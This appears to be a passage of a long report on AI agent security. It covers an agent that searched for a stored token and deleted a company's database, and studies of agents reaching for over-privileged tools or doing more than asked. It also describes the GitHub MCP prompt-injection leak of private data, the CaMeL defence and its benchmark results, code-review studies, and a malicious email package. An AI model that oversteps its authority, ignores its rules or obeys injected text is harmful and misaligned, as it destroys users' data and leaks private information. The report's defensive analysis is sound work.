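Copies at Railway saved the data, but PocketOS didn't know whether they existed and couldn't restore the data from them itself. A daily backup at another company, under a different credential, would have limited the loss to a day's bookings and let PocketOS start the recovery on Friday. Backups help with most causes of data loss, including human mistakes, though they don't prevent a deletion.

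The agent was also working under written rules, and it quoted two of them afterwards. One was never to guess, but the agent said it had guessed. The other was not to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, not with git (a program for tracking changes to code), so the git rule didn't literally apply. A person would probably have understood that the rule also covered more destructive actions. Crane concludes that prompts are advisory, and that limits belong in the token system and the API.

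### What Railway changed

Railway made deletions through its API wait 48 hours, like those in the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how users choose a token's access. The first two changes would have let Crane undo this deletion, but they don't stop a token made for domains from deleting storage.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which lets users choose which projects the agent can reach and doesn't require them to store a token on their machine. According to Abdelwahab, the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but like AWS's gateway, they restrict only an agent that has no other means of access. The PocketOS agent had a shell and a stored token, so adding the MCP server would have made no difference unless someone had also removed the token.

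### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

The PocketOS agent met an obstacle and used far more authority than its task required. One incident can't show how common this is, so Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with simulated tools in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 scenarios in fields such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have more authority than the task needs, such as by skipping an approval step or acting on every user's account.

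Two models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient. Otherwise, an agent might have chosen a powerful tool because no ordinary tool could do the job. When the agent calls an ordinary tool, the call fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent then has up to five turns to retry, try another tool or stop.

Yang and colleagues measured how often an agent used a powerful tool while at least one ordinary tool was still untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3 8B did it in 64.9%. The rates for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool more often after ordinary tools had failed. It did so in only five scenarios before trying any ordinary tool, in 13 after one had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

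*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models. Each ordinary tool failed on its first call and worked on its second, while a powerful tool worked on the first call. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. A powerful tool bypasses the checks by writing directly to the employee database. When the first call to the personnel system returns a maintenance error, the agent only has to call it again.

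Without special guidance, models' rates on Yang and colleagues' measure ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4% for Qwen3 30B. The measure understates the problem because it doesn't count cases where an agent uses a powerful tool after trying all three ordinary tools once. Kimi K2.5 scored only 18.0% but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios, even though a retry would have worked.

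The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, they told the agent to use the fewest permissions necessary and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one. In the second, they labelled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point.

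| Model | No guidance | Privilege labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 74.4 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.4 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

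Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5 397B with no guidance tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels marking which tools were powerful, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both the labels and the instruction to retry, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

Together, the two remedies raised the share of all scenarios that Qwen3.5 397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. For five of the eight models, this share stayed below a third under every condition.

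Some low rates in the table come from agents that didn't finish the job. With no guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many owners would prefer that to a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, and labels cut its completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%.

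As a check, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the privilege labels with labels giving each tool's typical response time. The new labels didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any of the models, so the privilege information mattered, not just the extra text. In a smaller test on two models, privilege labels still helped when 30% of the scores were random. This suggests that labels can be useful despite some honest mistakes, but also that an agent may trust a false label. As with MCP's "read-only" annotations, the labels for an untrusted tool need to come from someone other than its author.

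Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using unnecessarily powerful tools. Yang and colleagues found that such training cut Qwen2.5 7B's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to change one record isn't obviously harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse it, but it may still choose an administrator's tool to make the change. Training aimed at the choice of tool worked better, reducing Qwen3 8B's rate of unnecessary use from 64.9% to 27.0%.

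### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also exceed its task even when each of its tools is harmless. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests that involved private data. A user who asks a banking agent to "check my balance" needs one call, but the agent may also fetch card details and past transactions. The models made between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many calls as necessary. They made almost no extra calls when a request was precise, and about 2.7 times the necessary number when it was vague. The researchers interpreted requests strictly, but human judges agreed that 71% of the extra calls were unwanted.

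In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on harmless tasks with permission checks switched off. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and an old settings file. The settings file holds the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

When the request stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never exceeded those limits. Without that statement, it exceeded them in 17.1% of otherwise identical scenarios. The reported statistics imply about 76 pairs of runs, so the true rate with the statement could still be a few percent. Stating the scope clearly is well worth doing, but users rarely think of everything an agent shouldn't touch.

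How often agents went beyond the request depended more on the product than on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond it in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue, went beyond it in 0.2% to 4.5%. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not account for the whole difference.

A related study, *SNARE* (2026), found unauthorized actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, over 10,000 runs. The study adapts its scenarios to draw out this behavior, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary jobs.

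### Removing the alternative

In August 2026, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues reported in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* how often agents kept to the tools they were given. The researchers wanted to compare the cost of using MCP tools with that of using a shell. In an early experiment, they connected GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs and then checked which tools the agents had called.

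Only six runs used the MCP tools alone. Another six used only the shell, six used both and three called no tools. The researchers also counted four runs that sent requests directly to GitHub's web interface, which must overlap with the other groups. Adding an instruction to use the MCP tools, identified by name, made no material difference.

The main experiment removed the alternatives instead. Runs assigned to the shell had no MCP server, and all 25 with a record of their tool calls complied. Runs assigned to MCP still had a shell, but without GitHub credentials. Of the 17 with a record, 11 used only the MCP tools, three also ran shell commands, one also used a built-in note-keeping tool, and two never called an MCP tool. The agents fully followed the assignment only when the other interface was gone. The shell commands may not have been attempts to get around the restriction, because the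 task included editing a file.

The early experiment used a public repository and the main one used a private repository, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. The shell also wasn't clearly more privileged than the MCP tools, so the study is better evidence about whether agents keep to an assigned route than about whether they seek more power. It is still relevant to any business that adds narrow tools to an agent with a shell and assumes the agent will use the narrow tools.

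Instructions can work better when they are exact. In *OVERACT*, a prompt that listed exactly the tools each request needed removed almost all the extra calls without reducing completion. But when Zhang and colleagues allowed a few more tools, extra calls rose roughly in proportion. A business seldom knows in advance exactly which tools a request will need.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them and has authorization. An email agent that is summarizing a message wouldn't see the tool for sending one. If the user then asks for a reply and the program has confirmed the recipient, the sending tool appears. In their simulated tests, this stopped prompt injections from triggering the hidden tools, without preventing authorized tasks. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorization.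 It also wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent from using its shell.

### What simulated tools can show about deployed agents

With simulated tools, researchers can test which tool an agent chooses when all of them would work. This is hard to study in a real system because outsiders often can't tell whether the ordinary tool would have worked. Nobody has established, for example, whether the PocketOS agent could have fixed the mismatch with the access it already had. In a simulation, researchers can also let an agent choose a dangerous tool thousands of times without harming anyone.

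The exact rates don't carry over to deployed agents. Using the same scenarios, Yang and colleagues measured rates of 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 31.8% for DeepSeek v3.2, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% and 18.6%. Differences in how the researchers ran the models, including the order of the tools, may explain some of the gap. A business's own agent could differ from both results by just as much.

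The scenarios also differ from the PocketOS case in that they give the agent three powerful tools, some with names that make the danger nearly obvious, such as "admin_force_hierarchy_change". The PocketOS agent had to search for a token and write the request itself. A test with a fixed list of tools can't measure how often agents go looking for credentials.

A good result in such a test may therefore be of little use in predicting how a model will behave in a particular product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of early escalation in Parkinson and colleagues' study, at 1.5%. In Qu and colleagues' tests of real products, the same model went beyond the user's request in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. The two studies measured different behaviors, so their results don't conflict, but a buyer who had read only the simulated result would have had no warning that the model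 might go beyond a user's request.

The effect of failures is more likely to carry over to other settings than the exact rates. When Parkinson and colleagues ran the scenarios without failures on the two small Qwen3 models, the agents used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of them. A business that tests its agent only when everything works could therefore miss most of the problem. It could instead make the ordinary tools fail in a test environment, leave a harmless decoy token in an unrelated file, and see whether the agent uses the token.

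## Safe tools that are unsafe together: the GitHub data-leak demonstration

PocketOS lost its database because a token could do more than its owner knew, but an agent can also cause harm with tools that work exactly as described. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents read and change projects on GitHub. Text in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private information.

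### A leak without a faulty tool

Anyone can read a public GitHub repository and report a bug in it, while private repositories are restricted. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with both public and private repositories. The researchers put a prompt injection in a bug report on the public project, a simple game, and asked an agent to look at the project's open reports. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. It read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the game, where anyone could see it. The leaked information included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

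A reviewer who read the server's code would have found no reason to reject it. A tool for reading bug reports should return what people wrote, owners should be able to read their private repositories, and a proposed change to a public project should be public. Invariant Labs stresses that the code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server alone.

Requiring approval for each action might have stopped the leak. Claude's desktop application asks before each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls. A user who was still reviewing them would have seen the agent open a private repository while working on a public one.

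Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way of borrowing authority. An outsider can't open the private repositories, but the agent can, and the outsider's text steers the agent. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

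### Three conditions for a leak

Three weeks after the demonstration, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, which means any text or images an attacker could control.
- It has a way to send data out.

GitHub's server met all three conditions by itself. More often, users create the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, none of whom can see the whole set. When researchers find such a leak in a finished product, Willison notes, the vendor usually fixes it quickly by blocking the route the data takes out, but nobody does this for users who combine the tools themselves.

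The three conditions also make a large catalog easier to review. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for a person to consider one by one. A reviewer can instead check each tool against each condition, which takes 60 checks, and then see whether the tools together meet all three.

The check has to cover every agent that can pass material to another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what several agents can do together. For example, one agent might read web pages and save notes in a shared folder, and a second agent with access to the company's mail might read those notes. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, and gives a worked example but does not test the method on real systems.

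### Reading mail, reading web pages and sending mail

Suppose an assistant can have up to three tools. The first reads mail, but only messages from colleagues. The second reads web pages from a stored collection, so opening a page sends nothing to the page's owner. The third sends mail to any address.

| Tools | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | Can an outsider steal data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
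| Read mail, read pages | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read mail, send mail | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read pages, send mail | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two of these tools lack one condition for a leak, and adding the third supplies it. Once the agent has all three, instructions on a web page can direct it to search the mail and send what it finds to a stranger. A reviewer may have already approved the third tool for another assistant, where it was harmless.

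These pairs are safe only because the first two tools are unusually restricted. A normal mail reader shows messages from anyone, so it supplies both private data and untrusted text, and adding the sending tool makes a leak possible without any web pages. A normal web reader can open any address, so an agent can put private data into the address it requests, and the site's owner can read it in the server's log. Reading mail and reading the web are therefore enough for a leak, even though neither tool sounds like a way to send anything. Even the restricted mail reader lets in untrusted text if a colleague forwards an outsider's message.

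"Safe" here means only that an outsider can't steal data. An agent that reads pages and sends mail could still send a false message in the user's name.

The owner could remove one condition by making a tool narrower. If the sending tool's code accepts only the user's own address, the assistant can still deliver summaries but can't mail them to a stranger. If the tool saves drafts instead of sending messages, the user sees each message and its recipient before sending it.

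### Rules about more than one call

Invariant Labs recommends a rule that lets the agent work with only one repository per session. A program outside the model, which Invariant Labs sells, compares each call with the earlier ones and blocks any call to a second repository. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated leak when the agent tried to access the private repositories. It also blocks legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another, and it doesn't cover other tools, such as mail.

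GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. This stops a serious kind of leak, but the check isn't suited to catching private details such as a salary or a plan to move, which don't look like passwords. In December, GitHub (2025) let users enable individual tools and added a lockdown mode, in which the agent sees text in public repositories only from people who have permission to change the code.

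Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted bug report, but it also hides honest reports from outsiders, and reading those may be the reason for using an agent. According to Docker's *CVE 2026 48529*, the mode has also had a flaw that could make the server reuse the saved result of one user's access check for another user, which might let an outsider's text through, so the code that enforces a limit needs review as much as the tools do.

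### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading anything

A more general defence is to restrict how agents work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

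CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model plans and has no access to untrusted text, while another reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, shows what CaMeL adds with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

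1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the second model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The second model reads the email and has to return an email address. An attacker's text can make it return the wrong address but can't add a step to the program.
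4. The interpreter tags the address with its source, the email. Tags also record who may read a value.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for the mail tool, which allows the call only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

The 2023 design had no tags or policies, so an attacker who couldn't change the plan could still change Bob's address and receive the message. CaMeL's last two steps prevent this attack.

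If a CaMeL agent had handled the GitHub request, its program would have read the public bug reports and summarized them. The program would have contained no step for opening a private repository, so the planted text could not have made the agent open one. Plan approval is also more useful with CaMeL, because the program is complete before the agent reads anything.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office work, banking, travel and workplace chat (Slack). It also plants prompt injections in the material the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original CaMeL completed 67% of the ordinary tasks.

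Several groups ran CaMeL again in 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed 49 with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the variation probably comes from the models and from how each group adapted the code. The low scores also have two causes that a business would handle differently. The planning model may write a program that doesn't do the job, which a better model could fix, or it may write a sound program that breaks a policy.

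In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands isolated the effect of CaMeL's policies by running it on the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies on and off. The table leaves out the attack runs that did not finish.

| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
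| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Writing the plan first stopped nearly every attack. The policies stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, a third model also completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, which suggests that the policies, rather than the model, limit how many can be completed. Many of these tasks ask the agent to act on untrusted data, for example by paying a bill described in a file.

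The policies may be more useful than this comparison suggests. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that would never appear in the program. A real attacker could concentrate on cases like the other 47, where the program already contains the necessary call and the attacker only has to change the data.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models with and without CaMeL, dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents. CaMeL without policies cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence.

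Newer models resist the attacks in this benchmark well, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that in July 2026 none of 720 attempts worked against three new Claude models when a classifier also screened their actions, but would like more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent, 720 failures would be compatible with a success rate of about 0.4%, and the attempts came from only 72 scenarios.

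Planning without seeing the data has drawbacks even when no policy blocks anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a separate set of industrial tasks and found that it lowered completion rates by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Developers must also describe in advance what form each tool's results will take, because the planning model needs this information to write its plan. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

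### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, and that every call satisfies its policy. These guarantees don't depend on a model recognizing an attack, but they do assume that the user's request is honest and that the interpreter tracks every value correctly.

The second assumption doesn't fully hold. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the result count as trusted. They also found that a program could reveal a secret through which steps it skipped, or through repeated failures and retries. Their own interpreter closes such gaps with machine-checked proofs. An agent built on it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, partly because its planning model can mark particular untrusted data as acceptable before anyone has read it.

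Attacks still succeeded against that agent in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks their system is meant to stop. A user who tells an agent to follow a document lets the document's author influence what the agent does, and tracking the data can't show whether that author is honest.

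CaMeL also doesn't check whether an answer is true, so an attacker's email can still produce a misleading summary. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that the summary may repeat a malicious instruction to the user, who could then follow it.

### Who writes the policies, and when the user decides

People have to write and maintain a policy for each tool that needs one, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden. For AgentDojo they used 28 policies, each a short Python function that receives the proposed call and the tags on its arguments. One lets the agent change a bank password only if the new password came from the user. A reviewer can read that policy in seconds, but a company with hundreds of tools would have hundreds of policies, and Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules.

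Tagging data correctly also takes judgment. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose description is trusted only if the user wrote it.

When a policy doesn't allow a call, the system can ask the user. The benchmark has no user to ask, so it counts the task as blocked. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, policies blocked at least 17 of the 97 ordinary tasks and perhaps as many as 26. If real work resembled the benchmark, a user would have to decide about roughly one task in five. The user would answer far fewer questions than if every call needed approval, and each question would be about a specific concern, such as an unknown recipient. Willison still worries that people asked many such questions will say yes to everything.

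A policy that examines one call at a time can't require something to happen later. For example, a security team may want every incident ticket closed or passed on before the agent finishes. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, works out the paths that the program could take and checks them against such rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports the violation to the planning model, which rewrites the program. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for such a team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result doesn't show how often a business would need such rules.

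### Agents that are safe only on their own

CaMeL agents can be unsafe in combination. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent asked a second agent for job applicants' details and told a third to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator treated the details as untrusted, but it included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. An injection in the applicant database therefore reached the third agent's planning model, and that agent also sent the details to an outsider.

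Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data separately. The coordinator tells the next agent to send "the provided content" and passes the summary as a value that its planning model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but completion on the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

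### Why these policies need typed tools

A policy on sending mail works because the tool call names the recipient. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that work by screen and mouse, but left out the policies because a click has no fixed meaning. The planning model has to prepare for whatever the screen might show. An average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

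An attacker can't add a step to these plans, but can influence which branch the program takes. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site.

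## Reviewing a tool's code: software maintainers and the postmark-mcp server

A CaMeL policy can check the recipient named in a call to a mail tool, but not whether the tool's code sends the message only to that recipient. Someone has to read the code to check that. Amazon has a person review each replacement tool before use, but hasn't reported what those reviewers catch. Open-source software offers better evidence because its maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, regularly review code they didn't write.

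### Changes that had already passed their tests

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark takes real problems from open-source projects and uses automated tests to decide whether an agent has fixed each one. METR wanted to know how many of the fixes that passed the tests would have been good enough to merge, or accept into the project.

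The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, and 265 of these changes had passed the tests. METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. It didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written any of the changes.

The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model. But they accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

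The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes contained bugs or didn't fix the problem, some broke code elsewhere in the project, and some were of poor quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more changes that passed the tests but didn't work properly. Claude 4 Opus produced fewer outright failures and more changes whose only fault was poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality.

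For a narrow tool, bugs and breakages matter more than style. A refund tool can enforce its limit even if its code is clumsy, but not if it miscounts earlier refunds, a bug its tests may miss. METR's study is good evidence that people find faults of this kind after the tests have passed.

The study is weaker evidence about how often maintainers would find such problems today. The newest model it tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run tests. Their refusals were partly a matter of taste, since they rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least four-fifths of the way to mergeable but accepted only 68%.

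Tests can also reject good code. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that a project's tests may be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. But when METR had its maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid change for only one problem.

### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). It released the current version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

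The developers wrote down in advance what an acceptable change must do. Some of these criteria are blocking, and a change that fails one scores zero. Other changes get a weighted score, so a model's result is not the percentage of its changes that a maintainer would merge.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and Grok 4.7 28.6%. All three had scored higher on version 1.1, where Opus 5.5 reached 54.6%. The new version has stricter criteria and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. The scores don't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

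Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of the code without mentioning a similar part that has the same bug. Likewise, an agent asked to cap a shop's refunds might overlook a second function that issues store credit. A test written for the original request would pass, but a reviewer who knew the shop would have a fair chance of noticing the omission.

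Cognition also found that maintainers miss problems in the code they merge. It had people and models audit changes that the projects had already merged, and the audits often revealed subtle cases that the code didn't handle properly. Cognition's reference solution now differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks, though the differences may not all be corrections. In one project, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person had reviewed the finding.

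### Measuring what reviewers miss

Neither METR nor Cognition can say what share of faults reviewers miss, because nobody knew beforehand how many faults the code contained. A better experiment would plant known faults in model-written tools of different sizes and count how many of them reviewers find in different reading times. Experiments of this kind from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so there is little evidence on human reviewers, and the least on the effect of reading time. METR's maintainers recorded how long each review took, but without known faults, those times can't show whether slower readers catch more.

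The closest measurements are of code reviews done by models. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight review agents on 265 changes that had introduced security bugs into real software, such as the Redis database and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On average, the agents found 73.1% of the memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of a block of memory, but only 51.5% of the logic errors, in which the code runs but does the wrong thing.

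Logic errors are a greater worry than memory flaws in a narrow tool, because memory flaws are rare in a language like Python. Code that compares a refund with the wrong limit, for example, has a logic error. About a third of the logic errors in the test came from V8, where the agents did worst overall, but even with V8 excluded, every agent found fewer logic errors than memory flaws.

These results can't show whether models review better or worse than people. All 265 changes had already entered their projects, so any person who reviewed them had missed the bug. A fair comparison would also need bugs that people had caught.

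### Whether small tools are easier to review

A common argument for narrow tools is that their code is short enough for a person to check. Model reviewers do find a larger share of the bugs in small changes. In the test of 265 changes, the typical change touched four files and 173 lines. Every agent found a smaller share of the bugs in changes that touched more than five files, although for two agents the difference could be due to chance. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), another test of review agents, found that larger changes multiplied the odds of catching a bug by 0.591, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 37%.

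The evidence on people is less direct. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined agent-written changes on GitHub and found that whether people accepted a change was strongly associated with its size. But the study used the length of the description to measure size, and it did not assess whether people were right to accept the changes.

Short code still needs review, though. The changes in METR's study were small, with human versions averaging about 17 lines, but maintainers still refused many agent versions that had passed automated tests. The tests had missed real bugs in code that anyone could read in a few minutes.

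*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with even smaller pieces of code. The researchers planted one bug in each of five short Python functions and asked models to find them. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found all five in every run. When finding a bug required knowledge of the code's field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the model flagged an unrelated assumption and declared the function correct. Four models from three families showed the same range in a further 100 runs. Five functions per experiment is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that a bug in a short function can go unnoticed by every reviewer who doesn't know what the function should do.

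Suppose the shop's refund tool enforces the 50-dollar limit by adding up earlier refunds on an order before it allows another. The code is 30 lines long and looks right, but it counts only completed refunds, and the payment service keeps each refund pending for an hour. The tool would therefore allow two 40-dollar refunds on the same order, a minute apart. A reviewer who reads every line will miss this unless they know how the payment service works or the specification requires the tool to count pending refunds.

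A reviewer may also need to look at code outside the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analyzed 92,042 review comments on agent-written changes in 2,034 GitHub repositories. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something elsewhere in the project, and the odds rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. A narrow tool should be easier to review in this respect if it keeps its logic in one file, but not if it calls functions from all over a large program.

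Small tools are therefore easier to review when the reviewer has a clear statement of what the tool should do. Amazon's procedure gave its reviewers something like this for 43 of its 44 tools. The remaining tool was based on an ambiguous step and used the wrong averaging period.

### An email tool with one added line

Review can also fail because the code changes afterwards. postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for businesses. It was on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, Postmark hadn't made this package and had never published its own MCP server on npm.

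A developer copied the code of Postmark's real server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. For 15 versions, the package sent email as it should. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the Bcc field of every message, so the developer received a copy without the other recipients knowing. Those messages could include invoices and password resets. The agent made the same calls as before and got the same reports of success. The security company Koi discovered the copying.

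People had probably relied on postmark-mcp for much less time than the months Koi describes before it turned malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, 2025, and the malicious version to September 17. The Hacker News (2025) confirms the second date. If the upload date is also right, the developer published all 15 clean versions in about two days, and the long list of versions made the package look more established than it was.

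The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi estimates that about 300 organizations leaked between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, based on a guess that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The email company Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads, which would fit a package available for little more than a week. Koi also sells a product that detects such packages, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

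Koi contacted the developer, who removed the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but existing ones would go on copying emails until their owners uninstalled them.

### Which checks would have caught it

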